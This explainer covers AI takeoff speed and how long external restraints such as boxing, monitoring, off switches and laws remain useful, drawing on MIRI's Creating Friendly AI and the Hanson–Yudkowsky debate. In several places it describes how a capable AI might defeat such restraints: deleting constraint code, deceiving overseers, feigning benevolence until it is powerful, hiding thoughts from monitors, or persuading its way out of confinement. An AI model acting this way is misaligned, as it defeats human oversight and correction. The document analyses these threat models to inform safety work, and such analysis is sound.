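# Takeoff speed and how long external restraints on AI stay useful

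## What restraints and takeoff are, and how speed sets the time available

An external restraint on an artificial intelligence (AI) is anything outside the AI's own goals that limits what it can do. Examples are cutting a system off from the internet, monitoring its outputs, keeping an off switch, requiring a person's approval before it acts, and making laws about its use. The main alternative is to build an AI whose goals are good for people. Since 2001 researchers have disputed how useful restraints would be against an AI more capable than the people guarding it. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and much of the dispute depends on how long it would last.

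### Restraints and goals

A child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle is an everyday restraint. It doesn't change what a toddler wants, and it works only because a toddler can't yet push down and twist at the same time. An adult can open the bottle in a second, but is kept safe by their goals, since they don't want to swallow forty tablets. The cap is useful from the day the child can reach the shelf until the child learns to open it, perhaps some years later. By then, with luck, the child knows what the tablets do. A restraint that will eventually fail can therefore still be worth having, provided a better safeguard is in place before it does.

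A restraint is external if it leaves an AI's goals unchanged, even if it is part of the AI's own code. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, a 2013 explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, describes filters that would cancel an AI's harmful actions and censors that would suppress its harmful plans. Both could be part of the AI's code, but the AI would keep whatever goal produced the plan and would therefore have a reason to remove them. The FAQ predicts that a superintelligence (a mind much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) would succeed in removing them, by deleting the constraining code, building a new machine without it, or fooling people into removing it.

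An AI with the goal of avoiding harm would have no such reason. But that goal is hard to define. If "harm" means pain, an AI could meet the goal by rewiring people so that they feel none. MIRI pursued this second route under the name Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's programme for building AI whose own goals are good for humans and stay that way.

The FAQ's argument against constraints is about superintelligence. It is much weaker when applied to a system that is only somewhat better at some tasks than its overseers, meaning the people, institutions and weaker AI systems that apply a restraint. Even for confinement, MIRI claimed only that it would probably not work "in the long run", which could mean days or decades depending on the speed of takeoff.

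### Takeoff and its three speeds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential classification, in *Superintelligence* (2014), divides takeoffs by the time between the first AI of roughly human level and superintelligence. His three classes, as given in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), are fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades to centuries).

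What overseers can do depends on how long takeoff lasts. Over decades, governments can pass a law and replace it with a better one if it fails, and developers can test each system before building a slightly stronger one. Over months, people can tighten existing restraints but will struggle to create new institutions. Over hours, they can do almost nothing that they did not prepare beforehand. "Hard takeoff" usually refers to this last kind, which is too fast for people to respond to.

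Why would anyone expect hours or months, when AI took decades to get as far as it has? Bostrom's answer starts from a ratio, which Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, sets out as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve by adding effort. At first people supply most of the effort. At a point that Bostrom called crossover, the AI begins to supply most of it. From then on, when the AI improves its own design, its greater ability adds to the effort behind the next improvement. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

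Grace was not persuaded, and one of her examples shows how weak the loop can be before crossover. Suppose Google makes it 10 percent faster to find things with its search engine. Google's own staff spend perhaps half a percent of their working hours searching, so the company saves 0.05 percent of its time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback stays very small until the product does a large part of the company's work. Her example dates from 2014, and AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so people can now try to measure the strength of the loop. Sarma and colleagues think that tracking AI's contribution to AI research would give the most direct evidence on takeoff speed.

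A takeoff runs from "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level) to "superintelligence", but the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, calls both terms very slippery. She prefers to ask how quickly physical technology would advance once AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On the fast view she describes, software improvements alone produce vastly superhuman AI within months, and inventions that would have taken people centuries then take months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop of AI improving AI also has to run through factories and hardware, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

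Bostrom would have called that slow view "moderate". The meaning of "slow" has changed a lot since 2014, and people don't all use it to describe the same quantity. Paul Christiano, for example, defined a slow takeoff in 2018 by economic growth, as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

The clearest definitions of takeoff give a start, an end and a duration. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how states could verify agreements to restrain AI development, starts takeoff at a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends it at one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a developer at full speed, with half its computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety, would take 18 months to go from the first point to the second.

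### Speed, continuity and locality

Arguments about takeoff often conflate how fast progress is, whether it comes in sudden jumps, and whether it happens in one project or across the world. These can vary independently, and each affects restraints differently.

Progress can be continuous and still quick. Matthew Barnett (2019), in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, uses the example of generative adversarial networks, a technique for making artificial images. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of human faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. No project leapt ahead, and each paper made small improvements on the last and used more computing power. Someone who read every paper would not have been greatly surprised, but someone who spent those four years on a degree in another subject would have missed the whole development.

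In *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon complains that people say "slow" when they mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner by the calendar than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps with AI research at every stage, so the gains compound from early on, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody applies AI seriously to its own development until near the end. Raemon was only weakly confident that a smooth takeoff would be faster, but was more confident that officials who hear "slow takeoff" will think they have more years than they do.

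Continuity matters to overseers because it affects how closely the next system resembles the last one they tested. Barnett bases an argument for restraints on this. If every AI is only slightly better than its predecessors, it is also only slightly better than the AIs that people use to monitor it. Developers can then notice when a system is pursuing the wrong thing and shut it down, so a failure looks more like a botched product launch than a conquest. The argument is reasonable, but it also depends on developers having a working monitor that they trust before the next system arrives. If new generations come every week, last week's AI may be nearly as strong as this week's and still not be ready to monitor it.

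Locality concerns whether one project pulls away from everyone else. "Foom" is the extreme case, in which one small project's AI quickly outgrows the rest of the world combined. A large lead can also come from gradual progress. Barnett gives the example of the rifle, which became more accurate over decades but still gave the countries that could manufacture it a great advantage over those that could not. Locality largely determines who can apply restraints. Rivals, courts and governments have some means of checking any one developer when many have AI of similar strength. Once one project has outgrown everyone else, the only restraints left are those it put in place itself.

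Takeoff speed is easy to confuse with two other things. The first is the date at which human-level AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues note that it could arrive soon and the takeoff after it could still be gradual. The second is how fast AI spreads through the economy. Capability could advance quickly inside laboratories while ordinary businesses changed very little, and outsiders would then see few signs of it. This is a problem for any restraint that depends on a regulator or a court, because part of the time available may have passed before people outside the laboratories know that takeoff has started.

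### The window of usefulness

The window of usefulness is the time between when an AI first needs restraining and when restraints stop holding it. For the medicine bottle, the window runs from the day the child can reach the shelf to the day the child can open the cap.

Some simple arithmetic shows how speed enters. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a single number could measure capability and that this number doubled every *d* months. Suppose also that an AI needs restraining from level *L* upwards and defeats its restraints at level *U*. To get from *L* to *U*, capability has to double log₂(*U*/*L*) times, so

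window = *d* × log₂(*U*/*L*)

If *U* is eight times *L*, there are three doublings between them. The table gives the window for three speeds, and for a restraint that holds up to twice the level.

| Doubling time | Window if *U*/*L* = 8 | Window if *U*/*L* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 36 months | 48 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 1 day | 3 days | 4 days |

Doubling a restraint's strength adds only one doubling time to the window. That is a year in the first row, which would justify a lot of engineering, but a day in the last row. Changing the doubling time itself lengthens or shortens the whole window in proportion. A 36-month window with a one-day doubling time would require a restraint that lasts through about 1,095 doublings, which means holding an AI more capable than the first dangerous one by a factor with 330 digits. Someone who expects a takeoff of days therefore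 has good grounds for thinking that stronger restraints aren't worth much effort, and someone who expects years has good grounds for thinking they are, even if the two agree about how well restraints work.

The formula assumes a steady doubling time, but recursive self-improvement would make each doubling faster than the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, a restraint that holds for three doublings lasts 12 + 6 + 3 = 21 months instead of 36. A restraint twice as strong lasts only six weeks longer, and no restraint, however strong, lasts beyond 24 months.

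Speed makes no difference if *U* lies below *L*. The restraint then fails before anyone needs it, even if progress is slow.

So far the overseers have stood still. Suppose instead that they improve, through better monitoring tools or AI assistants of their own, so that the level they can hold doubles every *c* months. The AI then gains on them by only 1/*d* − 1/*c* doublings a month, and the window becomes

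window = log₂(*U*/*L*) ÷ (1/*d* − 1/*c*)

where *U* is the level they can hold at the start. Take the four-month doubling time, which gave 12 months. If the overseers double their strength every 12 months, the window grows to 18 months, and if they do so every six months, it grows to 36. If they double every four months or faster, the AI never catches up. In this arithmetic only the difference between the two growth rates counts, so a quick takeoff with equally quick overseers is no worse than a slow one with slow overseers. Whether overseers could keep such a pace is another matter. Software that watches other software might double in strength in four months; a legislature will not.

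*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a capability–control gap as the capability of AI minus the capacity of people and safeguards to control it. The gap widens only while capability grows faster than control, so smooth progress can strain safeguards just as a sudden jump can. The paper cautions that the gap may widen for some time and stay within a safe margin, or may already be too large even if it isn't widening.

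*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes a more pessimistic possibility. It presents a mathematical model of an intelligence explosion in which a fixed share of research labour goes to oversight. In the model, capability grows without limit as a certain date approaches. If added labour improves oversight too little, oversight reaches only a finite level by that date, so a constant share of labour does not let it keep up with capability. Policy can still change how much time people have to intervene. The paper states that it assumes the ratio of oversight to capability measures whether oversight is adequate. Using the ratio *U*/*L* above in the same way is also an assumption.

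Neither AI capability nor the capacity to control it has an agreed unit, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that putting two unrelated scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. Even the meaning of "doubling" is unclear. A commenter in Grace's reading group asked whether one computer is twice as smart as another because it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather some days further ahead. The same progress might be a doubling on the first scale and one more equal step on the second.

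Sarma and colleagues describe one substitute measure, from the evaluation group METR: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete on its own with a 50% success rate. But a doubling in the length of programming tasks is not a doubling in the ability to get past a guard, and nobody knows how to convert between the two. The numbers in the table are therefore useful for comparing speeds with one another, but not for predicting a date.

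The usefulness of a window also depends on how long overseers take to act. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between important changes in deployed systems with the time people need to assess a change and respond adequately. When changes come faster than people can respond, safeguards do not necessarily fail, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and developers can hold a system back until the response is ready. Neither of these helps a restraint that has yet to be invented or voted on. In a three-day window, an existing confinement system is useful throughout, but a law that takes two years to pass comes too late. In a 36-month window, the same law would have a year left to work if legislators started on the first day.

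## Creating Friendly AI, 2001: why restraints were ruled out

MIRI's case for relying on an AI's goals goes back to June 2001, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In the roughly 200 pages of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how to design an AI that wants to help people and keeps wanting to as it rewrites itself. The institute planned to build such an AI, and he expected to be the lead researcher once coding began. He therefore focused on what an AI's builders should rely on, and discussed what governments might do only towards the end.

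Near the start, *Creating Friendly AI* sets a rule for the whole field that no solution may depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. It allows that such solutions might work "very well in the short term", but says that in the long term they would "fail utterly". It adds that the cautious assumption is that nobody can constrain an AI by force. Most external restraints break the rule, because a lock or a monitor works only while the AI can't get past it.

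So he accepted that restraints might be useful in the short term, but he expected the short term to be very short. His glossary defines a hard takeoff as one that goes from human level or below to far above it in days or hours. In such a takeoff, AIs of roughly human ability would exist "very briefly, if at all", so restraints would be useful only briefly.

### Designing for the heaviest load

Much of the argument depends on what "conservative" means. To be conservative, someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Their assumptions are opposite because each is guarding against the mistake that would hurt them. Yudkowsky argued similarly that a cautious futurist assumes AI will be weak and slow, while a cautious designer of Friendly AI should assume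 it will be powerful and quick. He listed six such contrasts, paraphrased below.

| Question | Cautious assumption in forecasting | Cautious assumption in designing Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| How does an AI improve itself? | Slowly, with human help or real-world experience | Rapidly and by itself, possibly with no human input |
| What must it have before self-improvement takes off? | Nearly human-level intelligence | No general intelligence at all |
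| How long does takeoff last? | Months or years, to a mind beyond human level | Weeks or hours, to superintelligence |
| How much does its way of thinking change? | A little | Drastically |
| How much power does it have? | It must cooperate with people to survive | It has its own advanced nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| What if the first version goes wrong? | Someone can always pull the plug | It must reach transhuman level without a single unrecoverable error |

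The two entries on takeoff have different end points. The slow AI takes months or years just to pass human level, whereas the fast one reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours, so their speeds differ by more than the times alone suggest.

The last row rules out the off switch. A second table of assumptions also rules out monitoring, since the designer should assume that an AI trying to hide unfriendly thoughts would probably succeed. The designer should also assume that the hardware makes errors, that many AIs with different goals exist, and that the programmers have made fundamental philosophical mistakes.

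The reason for accepting all this is that a design strong enough for a hard case should also work in an easier one. A bridge designed for tanks can carry minivans, but it isn't safe to drive a tank over a bridge designed for minivans. Similarly, an AI that stays friendly when it has its own nanotechnology will probably stay friendly when it controls traffic lights, but nobody should count on the reverse.

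Yudkowsky also argued that the stakes mattered, since a few million lives depend on an AI that controls a city's traffic, while billions depend on a transhuman AI. With a world population of six billion, a 0.1 percent chance of a transhuman AI puts an expected six million lives at stake, about as many as a 100 percent chance of the traffic AI. He said he was not a strict utilitarian who would settle the matter by multiplication, and he concluded only that designers should consider the stakes of a scenario as well as its likelihood when choosing which ones to prepare for.

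This is a good argument for making an AI's goals robust and for not relying on the off switch, but a weaker one for leaving the off switch out. Engineers who build for tanks still put up guardrails. The same multiplication also supports restraints, because one that is easy to add and has a 0.1 percent chance of saving billions of people would be well worth installing.

The bridge comparison also works only if the tank-proof bridge is finished on time. If a moderately capable AI arrives while the theory of Friendliness is still incomplete, people will need some way to get through the intervening years, and a design for handling superintelligence can't help them until it exists. Yudkowsky recognized that caution can go too far, and warned that one can always make the assumptions so severe that the problem becomes impossible. But he advised against giving up too early, since designing for the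 hard case might take less effort than people expected.

### Which reasons need a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky saw a hard takeoff as a worst case to design for, but he also wrote that he pictured an "ultrarapid takeoff" because he thought it was "actually the most likely scenario". He based this on recursive self-improvement, which he defended at length against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. He expected that, by default, a single AI would become superintelligent and then develop nanotechnology as fast as the physical steps allowed, potentially giving it nearly absolute physical power.

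This reason holds only if takeoff is fast, since a ten-year takeoff would extend the short term in which restraints may work very well to about a decade.

The engineering argument requires only a small chance of a hard takeoff. Someone who put the chance at one in a hundred would still have reason to design an AI's goals for it, so the argument holds even if the forecast turns out wrong. It would fail only if a hard takeoff were close to impossible, or if preparing for it took so much effort that nobody prepared for anything else.

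Yudkowsky's third reason concerns what he called the adversarial attitude, in which people imagine an AI as a person who may rebel and pile safeguards on safeguards to contain the rebellion. He objected that these safeguards come into play long after things have started to go wrong: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

He also had a technical objection, which applies to any AI that can modify itself. If the programmers insert a rule that nothing else in the AI's goals supports, the rule looks like a bug to the AI, so they have to add an inhibition that stops the AI from deleting it. They then need another inhibition to protect the first, and more to stop each new line of thought that leads back to the rule. Before long they have reason to fear every increase in the AI's ability. He called this the Adversarial Swamp.

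Yudkowsky instead proposed giving the AI reasons that it would accept. Gandhi could have chosen to become evil, but he cared about people and so did not want to. An AI with goals like that would not want to remove them, and it could even help with safeguards. For example, stray radiation might flip a bit in its memory and make it unfriendly by its own standards, so it would have a motive to help guard against such an accident. Yudkowsky was quite willing to have safeguards of this kind, such as a "flight recorder" that would log all of the AI's inputs in storage that nobody could later alter, and a cheaper version that would record its stream of thought where the AI could not tamper with it.

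The objection to the adversarial attitude does not depend on a fast takeoff, because the difficulties it describes would stall a twenty-year project as surely as a twenty-day one. But it applies only to restraints that the AI can reach and rewrite, which excludes locked doors and statutes because they are not in its source code. The remark that people have already lost once an AI stops wanting to be friendly assumes that they cannot repair it after its goals have failed. If the system is still weak when its programmers notice the failure, they can switch it off and correct it. Yudkowsky counted on this himself when he advised programmers to install the essential parts of the goal system while they could still change the AI from outside. The remark is true of an AI that is already too strong to correct, or that will be by the time its programmers notice the failure.

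The fourth and bleakest reason is that Yudkowsky thought an unfriendly transhuman AI was probably a total loss for humanity even in a locked basement with no internet access and only a VT100, an old text-only terminal. With internet access, he thought it definitely was. He gave no argument when he made this claim, but assigned the consequences of failure to "Singularity theory" and asked the reader to accept them for the moment. In a humorous list of film clichés about AI, he rated the idea of a newborn AI taking over the world's computer networks in five minutes as fairly realistic, because people are bad at network security. That helps explain the danger of an internet connection, but not the danger of a terminal in a basement, where the AI would presumably have to influence whoever was reading the screen.

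The basement claim is about an AI's ability to persuade, so it would apply equally to an AI that had taken forty years to develop that ability. Of the four reasons, this one depends least on takeoff speed, and in 2025 Yudkowsky said that his case for danger does not need a fast takeoff. But the claim covers only AIs that are already beyond human level, and he didn't say how far beyond they would have to be. It also leaves open how long a basement might hold earlier systems. His answer, that those systems would hardly exist, depends on the forecast.

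The reasons in *Creating Friendly AI* other than takeoff speed support the conclusion that people should not depend on restraints forever, or against a superintelligence. The stronger conclusion, that restraints are hardly worth building now, also requires a fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky also rejected legal restraints, for reasons that have little to do with takeoff. He expected legislators to choose whatever sounded most absolute, such as unbreakable versions of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. He thought even a law based on a correct theory would be hard to enforce, and compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in cleanly separated parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

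He thought a ban even less workable, since it would require more unity than humanity has. As computing power grew, AI would come within reach of states that ignored the ban, then smaller groups, and eventually a lone hacker. A slow takeoff removes none of these difficulties, though it would give legislators a chance to discover and replace a bad law, provided the first one wasn't fatal.

### Controlled ascent

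Surprisingly, *Creating Friendly AI* also includes a restraint that Yudkowsky designed himself. It grew out of his unease about Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko consisted mostly of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that could modify other heuristics, including the ones that did the modifying. Yudkowsky wrote that when Lenat first switched it on, the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. As far as he knew, nobody had worried about Eurisko, whereas Manhattan Project physicists reportedly put the chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million, and three of them still wrote a paper on it.

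In his account, a hard takeoff becomes possible once an AI has enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting its own code. Neither depends on how far the programmers have got with its goals, so an AI could become able to take off before doing so was safe. His remedy was a controlled ascent, a temporary slowdown in which the AI holds back while the programmers catch up. The idea made him "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous", because all that potential would be sitting there unused.

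For a primitive system, the slowdown could be a few lines of ordinary code. Yudkowsky imagined a program like Eurisko that makes 1,000 improvements on an average day. Each new heuristic, successful parameter adjustment or discovery counts as one improvement, and a counter tracks the total. In the simplest version, if the program makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours, it pages the programmers, saves its state and shuts down.

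He then decided that an immediate shutdown was excessive, even a little adversarial. In the revised version, the system stops pursuing self-improvement at 50,000 but stays switched on. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. The margin of 1,000 allows for automatic learning that may continue after the system stops trying to improve. An early warning to the programmers at 10,000 would also be useful.

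The system checks the counter every time it registers an improvement. Yudkowsky considered hourly checks too slow, because a machine that fully used the processors of the day might go "a very, very long way in an hour". Suppose a takeoff ran at a million improvements an hour. The count would pass 50,000 after three minutes and reach 51,000 within another four seconds. A check on every improvement would stop the system after about 51 days' worth of normal progress, while an hourly check might let through a million improvements, or nearly three years' worth.

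No programmer could do anything useful in those three minutes. The counter would work because it was already in place and ran at machine speed, and it would pause a minutes-long takeoff until the staff came in the next morning. The counter is an external restraint, though it sits in the AI's own code, and it becomes more useful as takeoff gets faster. A system that gradually worked up to 40,000 improvements a day would never trigger the 24-hour version.

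Yudkowsky described another version that would catch this slower kind of drift. It counts only the improvements made since a programmer last confirmed that all was well. At the normal rate of improvement, programmers who confirmed at the end of each working day would never trigger it, and even a two-week holiday would add only 14,000 to the count. If the system were making 10,000 improvements an hour while the programmers watched, they would have to confirm at least once every five hours to keep it running.

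He acknowledged that the counter tracked only the number of improvements, so a brilliant one added no more than a trivial one. It would also miss a system that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. And because nothing in the system's knowledge explained the counter, the system might mistake it for a bug and delete it. Still, he thought the counter gave 90 percent of the possible benefit for 10 percent of the effort, and he recommended it for every self-improving program, including those not intended to become general intelligences.

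The brake could only delay matters because a more mature AI would notice that it had lost eight hours, or that something had turned off its self-improvement, and would want to know why. Creating Friendly AI argues that from then on, a safeguard works only if the AI agrees with it. It therefore proposes moving the brake into the AI's goals, by giving the AI the belief that too much self-improvement without outside guidance might make it unfriendly later. In the paper's example, the value the AI places on further long-term growth falls from +1,000 to −100 when the count reaches 50,000, and to −10,000 after 51,000. The shift from restraint to goals would be gradual, so an AI of intermediate maturity would have both kinds of brake. It would want to stop improving at 50,000 and to shut down at 51,000, and a hard-coded shutdown at 51,050 would serve as a backup if it did neither.

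Yudkowsky noticed that an AI that fully understands why it should slow down probably has goals good enough to survive a takeoff at any speed, so slowing down gains little. He thought a simpler AI could still accept a request to slow down, provided it believed that it was fallible and that its programmers were a source of information about the right goals.

Even an AI willing to wait for its programmers would not wait indefinitely. At some point, which Yudkowsky called the Bayesian Boundary, it would understand them so well that it could predict everything they might tell it, and would gain nothing by waiting. He also doubted that any sound set of goals could justify a permanent halt, or a string of short ones that the AI came to regard as loss of nerve. Any pause also had to be short compared with the project's lead over its nearest rival, or a developer who cared less about safety would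 overtake the project. A slow takeoff might well tighten this last limit, since rivals would have longer to catch up.

Yudkowsky also had little wish to go slowly. He regarded military nanotechnology as a threat to the world and as a deadline for AI, and he saw no good reason for a Friendly AI not to advance to superintelligence at full speed. In a later essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he faulted his earlier self, "Eliezer2001", for failing to say "Stop" even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI. He suspected that one cause was a reluctance to lose momentum towards a future that had seemed "so right and so necessary". This criticism concerns his plans for his own project and does not refute his arguments about restraints, but it gives some reason to re-examine how readily he concluded that delay could achieve so little.

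### The argument from speed after 2001

In 2006 Yudkowsky drafted a shorter text that replaced the 2001 document as the usual introduction to Friendly AI. He wrote it, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, as a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where it appeared as Yudkowsky (2008). When he announced the chapter, he called it the new standard introduction and asked people to link to it instead of the 2001 document.

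The chapter argues that AI could advance quickly. Yudkowsky saw no reason why AIs should improve slowly and then stop forever at exactly the human level. He compared AI to a nuclear chain reaction. In 1933, when splitting a handful of nuclei took hours or weeks of work, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". But the slowness of that work was no guide to what would happen once a reaction could sustain itself. An AI might likewise make a huge jump in intelligence after passing some threshold in its ability to improve itself.

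The analogy is better evidence for a jump in capability than for any particular duration. Even so, a jump would be bad for restraints, because developers would have tested them only on systems from before the threshold.

The chapter also considers a gentler possibility, in which human institutions can reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give the friendly ones power that people can later revoke. The ability to revoke that power is an external restraint. A first-mover effect, as Yudkowsky called it, threatens this arrangement. A sufficiently intelligent AI might need only a short time, by human standards, to develop molecular nanotechnology or some equally quick means of acting on the world. The future would then depend mainly on the character of whichever AI reached that level of intelligence first. Institutions would have no later chance to revoke its power, so they would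 have to make the right choice beforehand.

By 2010 the institute was stating the forecast more cautiously. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that an intelligence explosion "may be sudden", but that an AI might also use up the easiest improvements first and find each later one harder. They still expected rapid improvement. They understood most of the field to believe that software was the bottleneck. If so, by the time someone wrote the right software, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. They added that humans are the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent one that could, so intelligence could probably go far beyond the human level.

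Some of the objections to restraints in *Creating Friendly AI* had nothing to do with speed. The paper argued that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because AI would bring such large benefits and competitive advantages. An unsafe AI might also imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because it could not pursue its goals if people destroyed it first, and a patient AI could keep this up for years. The paper also rejected adding a "conscience module" that would hold an AI back against its own preferences, and again used the example of Gandhi to explain what it proposed instead.

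Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the first AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence "more rapidly than researchers and policy-makers can develop adequate safety measures". Unlike the 2001 statement about speed, this one doesn't give a time in hours or weeks. It compares the AI's speed with that of its overseers, so even a five-year takeoff would be too fast if adequate safety measures took six years.

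## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, 2008: could one project outrun the world?

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated how AI would develop on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself until it outgrew everyone else combined, which would leave nobody outside strong enough to restrain it. Hanson expected AI to speed up the whole economy, with many firms advancing more or less together.

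*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. It also includes the transcript of a second debate on the same themes, which Hanson and Yudkowsky held in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011.

### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky began with optimization, by which he meant hitting a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. Shuffling car parts at random will almost never produce a working car, so a working car shows that some optimizing process produced it. Natural selection and human thought are both such processes. Yudkowsky argued that both had hardly changed while their products accumulated. Natural selection produced cats, for example, without being redesigned by them, and people invented science with the same kind of brain that the first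 farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own code would break this pattern, because it could improve its own ability to optimize.

Yudkowsky didn't expect progress towards such an AI to be smooth, and *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) gives three reasons. The first is cascades, in which one improvement makes a different one possible. For example, farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to debt records, and then to writing. The effort behind each step may be constant, but the results come in bursts.

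In a cycle, a process repeatedly feeds its output back in as input. Yudkowsky's example was the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of further splits each split causes. If *k* is above 1, the reaction grows by itself.

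The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, his team slowly withdrew a control rod covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. After each of the early steps the radiation rose and then levelled off, because *k* was still below 1. If one new chain of splittings starts in every generation, the total settles at 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*), which is 100 for *k* = 0.99 and about 1,667 for *k* = 0.9994. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the reading would keep climbing. The pile now had a *k* of 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, becoming about 16,000 times as intense, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

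The difference between 0.9994 and 1.0006 is about 0.1%, but someone who had watched 56 layers being added and expected the 57th to have much the same effect would have been badly wrong.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) added a detail that matters more for restraints. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late, from the further breakdown of the fragments. Without these the pile's *k* was only 0.9946, so the growth had to wait for them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. The physicists could control the pile by hand because the chain reaction depended on the late neutrons, which slowed it down. They also had an automatic restraint. At 11:30 that morning, well before the pile went critical, a radiation detector had triggered an emergency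 rod, which shut the pile down.

Although Yudkowsky told the story as a warning, it is also a case in which external restraints held an explosive process. He pointed out that an AI would be harder to restrain because a capable one might try to undo its restraints, whereas uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out. Fermi also understood atoms well enough to predict when the pile would go critical, and nobody understands the design of minds that well.

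Yudkowsky's third reason is insight, meaning abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Evolution mostly lacks it. He imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5, then to add 6 to odd numbers, but never evolve general addition because the special cases cover most of what they need. He thought programmers who had insights into intelligence could gain a sudden lead over those who didn't, and he expected another jump when an AI could do AI theory for itself.

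To these he added recursion. Suppose that someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses such an algorithm itself. If it installs the new one, it becomes better at all its later work, including programming. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total receipts *y* grow at a constant rate, d*y*/d*t* = *m*. If the owner buys more bonds with it, growth depends on what has already accumulated:

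d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so *y* grows as e^(*mt*)

He warned that nobody could get a real forecast from such an equation. A loop can also run out of improvements, as Lenat's Eurisko did. He gave the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. If the first pass makes it 20 percent faster, and it uses the time saved to look for more speed-ups, the total gain might go from 20 to 24 to 24.8 percent and level off at 25. Each gain is only a fifth of the one before, which corresponds to a *k* of 0.2 in the pile.

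### Why he expected no long stay near human level

Yudkowsky thought that an AI in its early stages would stall almost at once if left to improve itself, so the programmers would do nearly all the work at first. Eventually the AI would make improvements large enough to lead to others, and progress should then either die out or explode. It would continue at a pace people could follow only if each improvement made the next one harder by just the right amount, which he called "flying through a keyhole". He used "fast takeoff" to mean one lasting weeks or hours.

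The evolution of the brain gave Yudkowsky some evidence that returns don't fall off below the human level. The human brain is about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and its prefrontal cortex about six times. If intelligence had sharply diminishing returns, the brain might have had to be a hundred or a thousand times as large as expected to reach the human level. Evolution also didn't slow down, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step that led to *Homo erectus*.

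Yudkowsky (2008) also argued from the speed of machines. *What I Think, If Not Why* estimated that a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. Measured in operations, the range between a week and a century is therefore narrow, and it would be a coincidence if a machine's growth fell within it.

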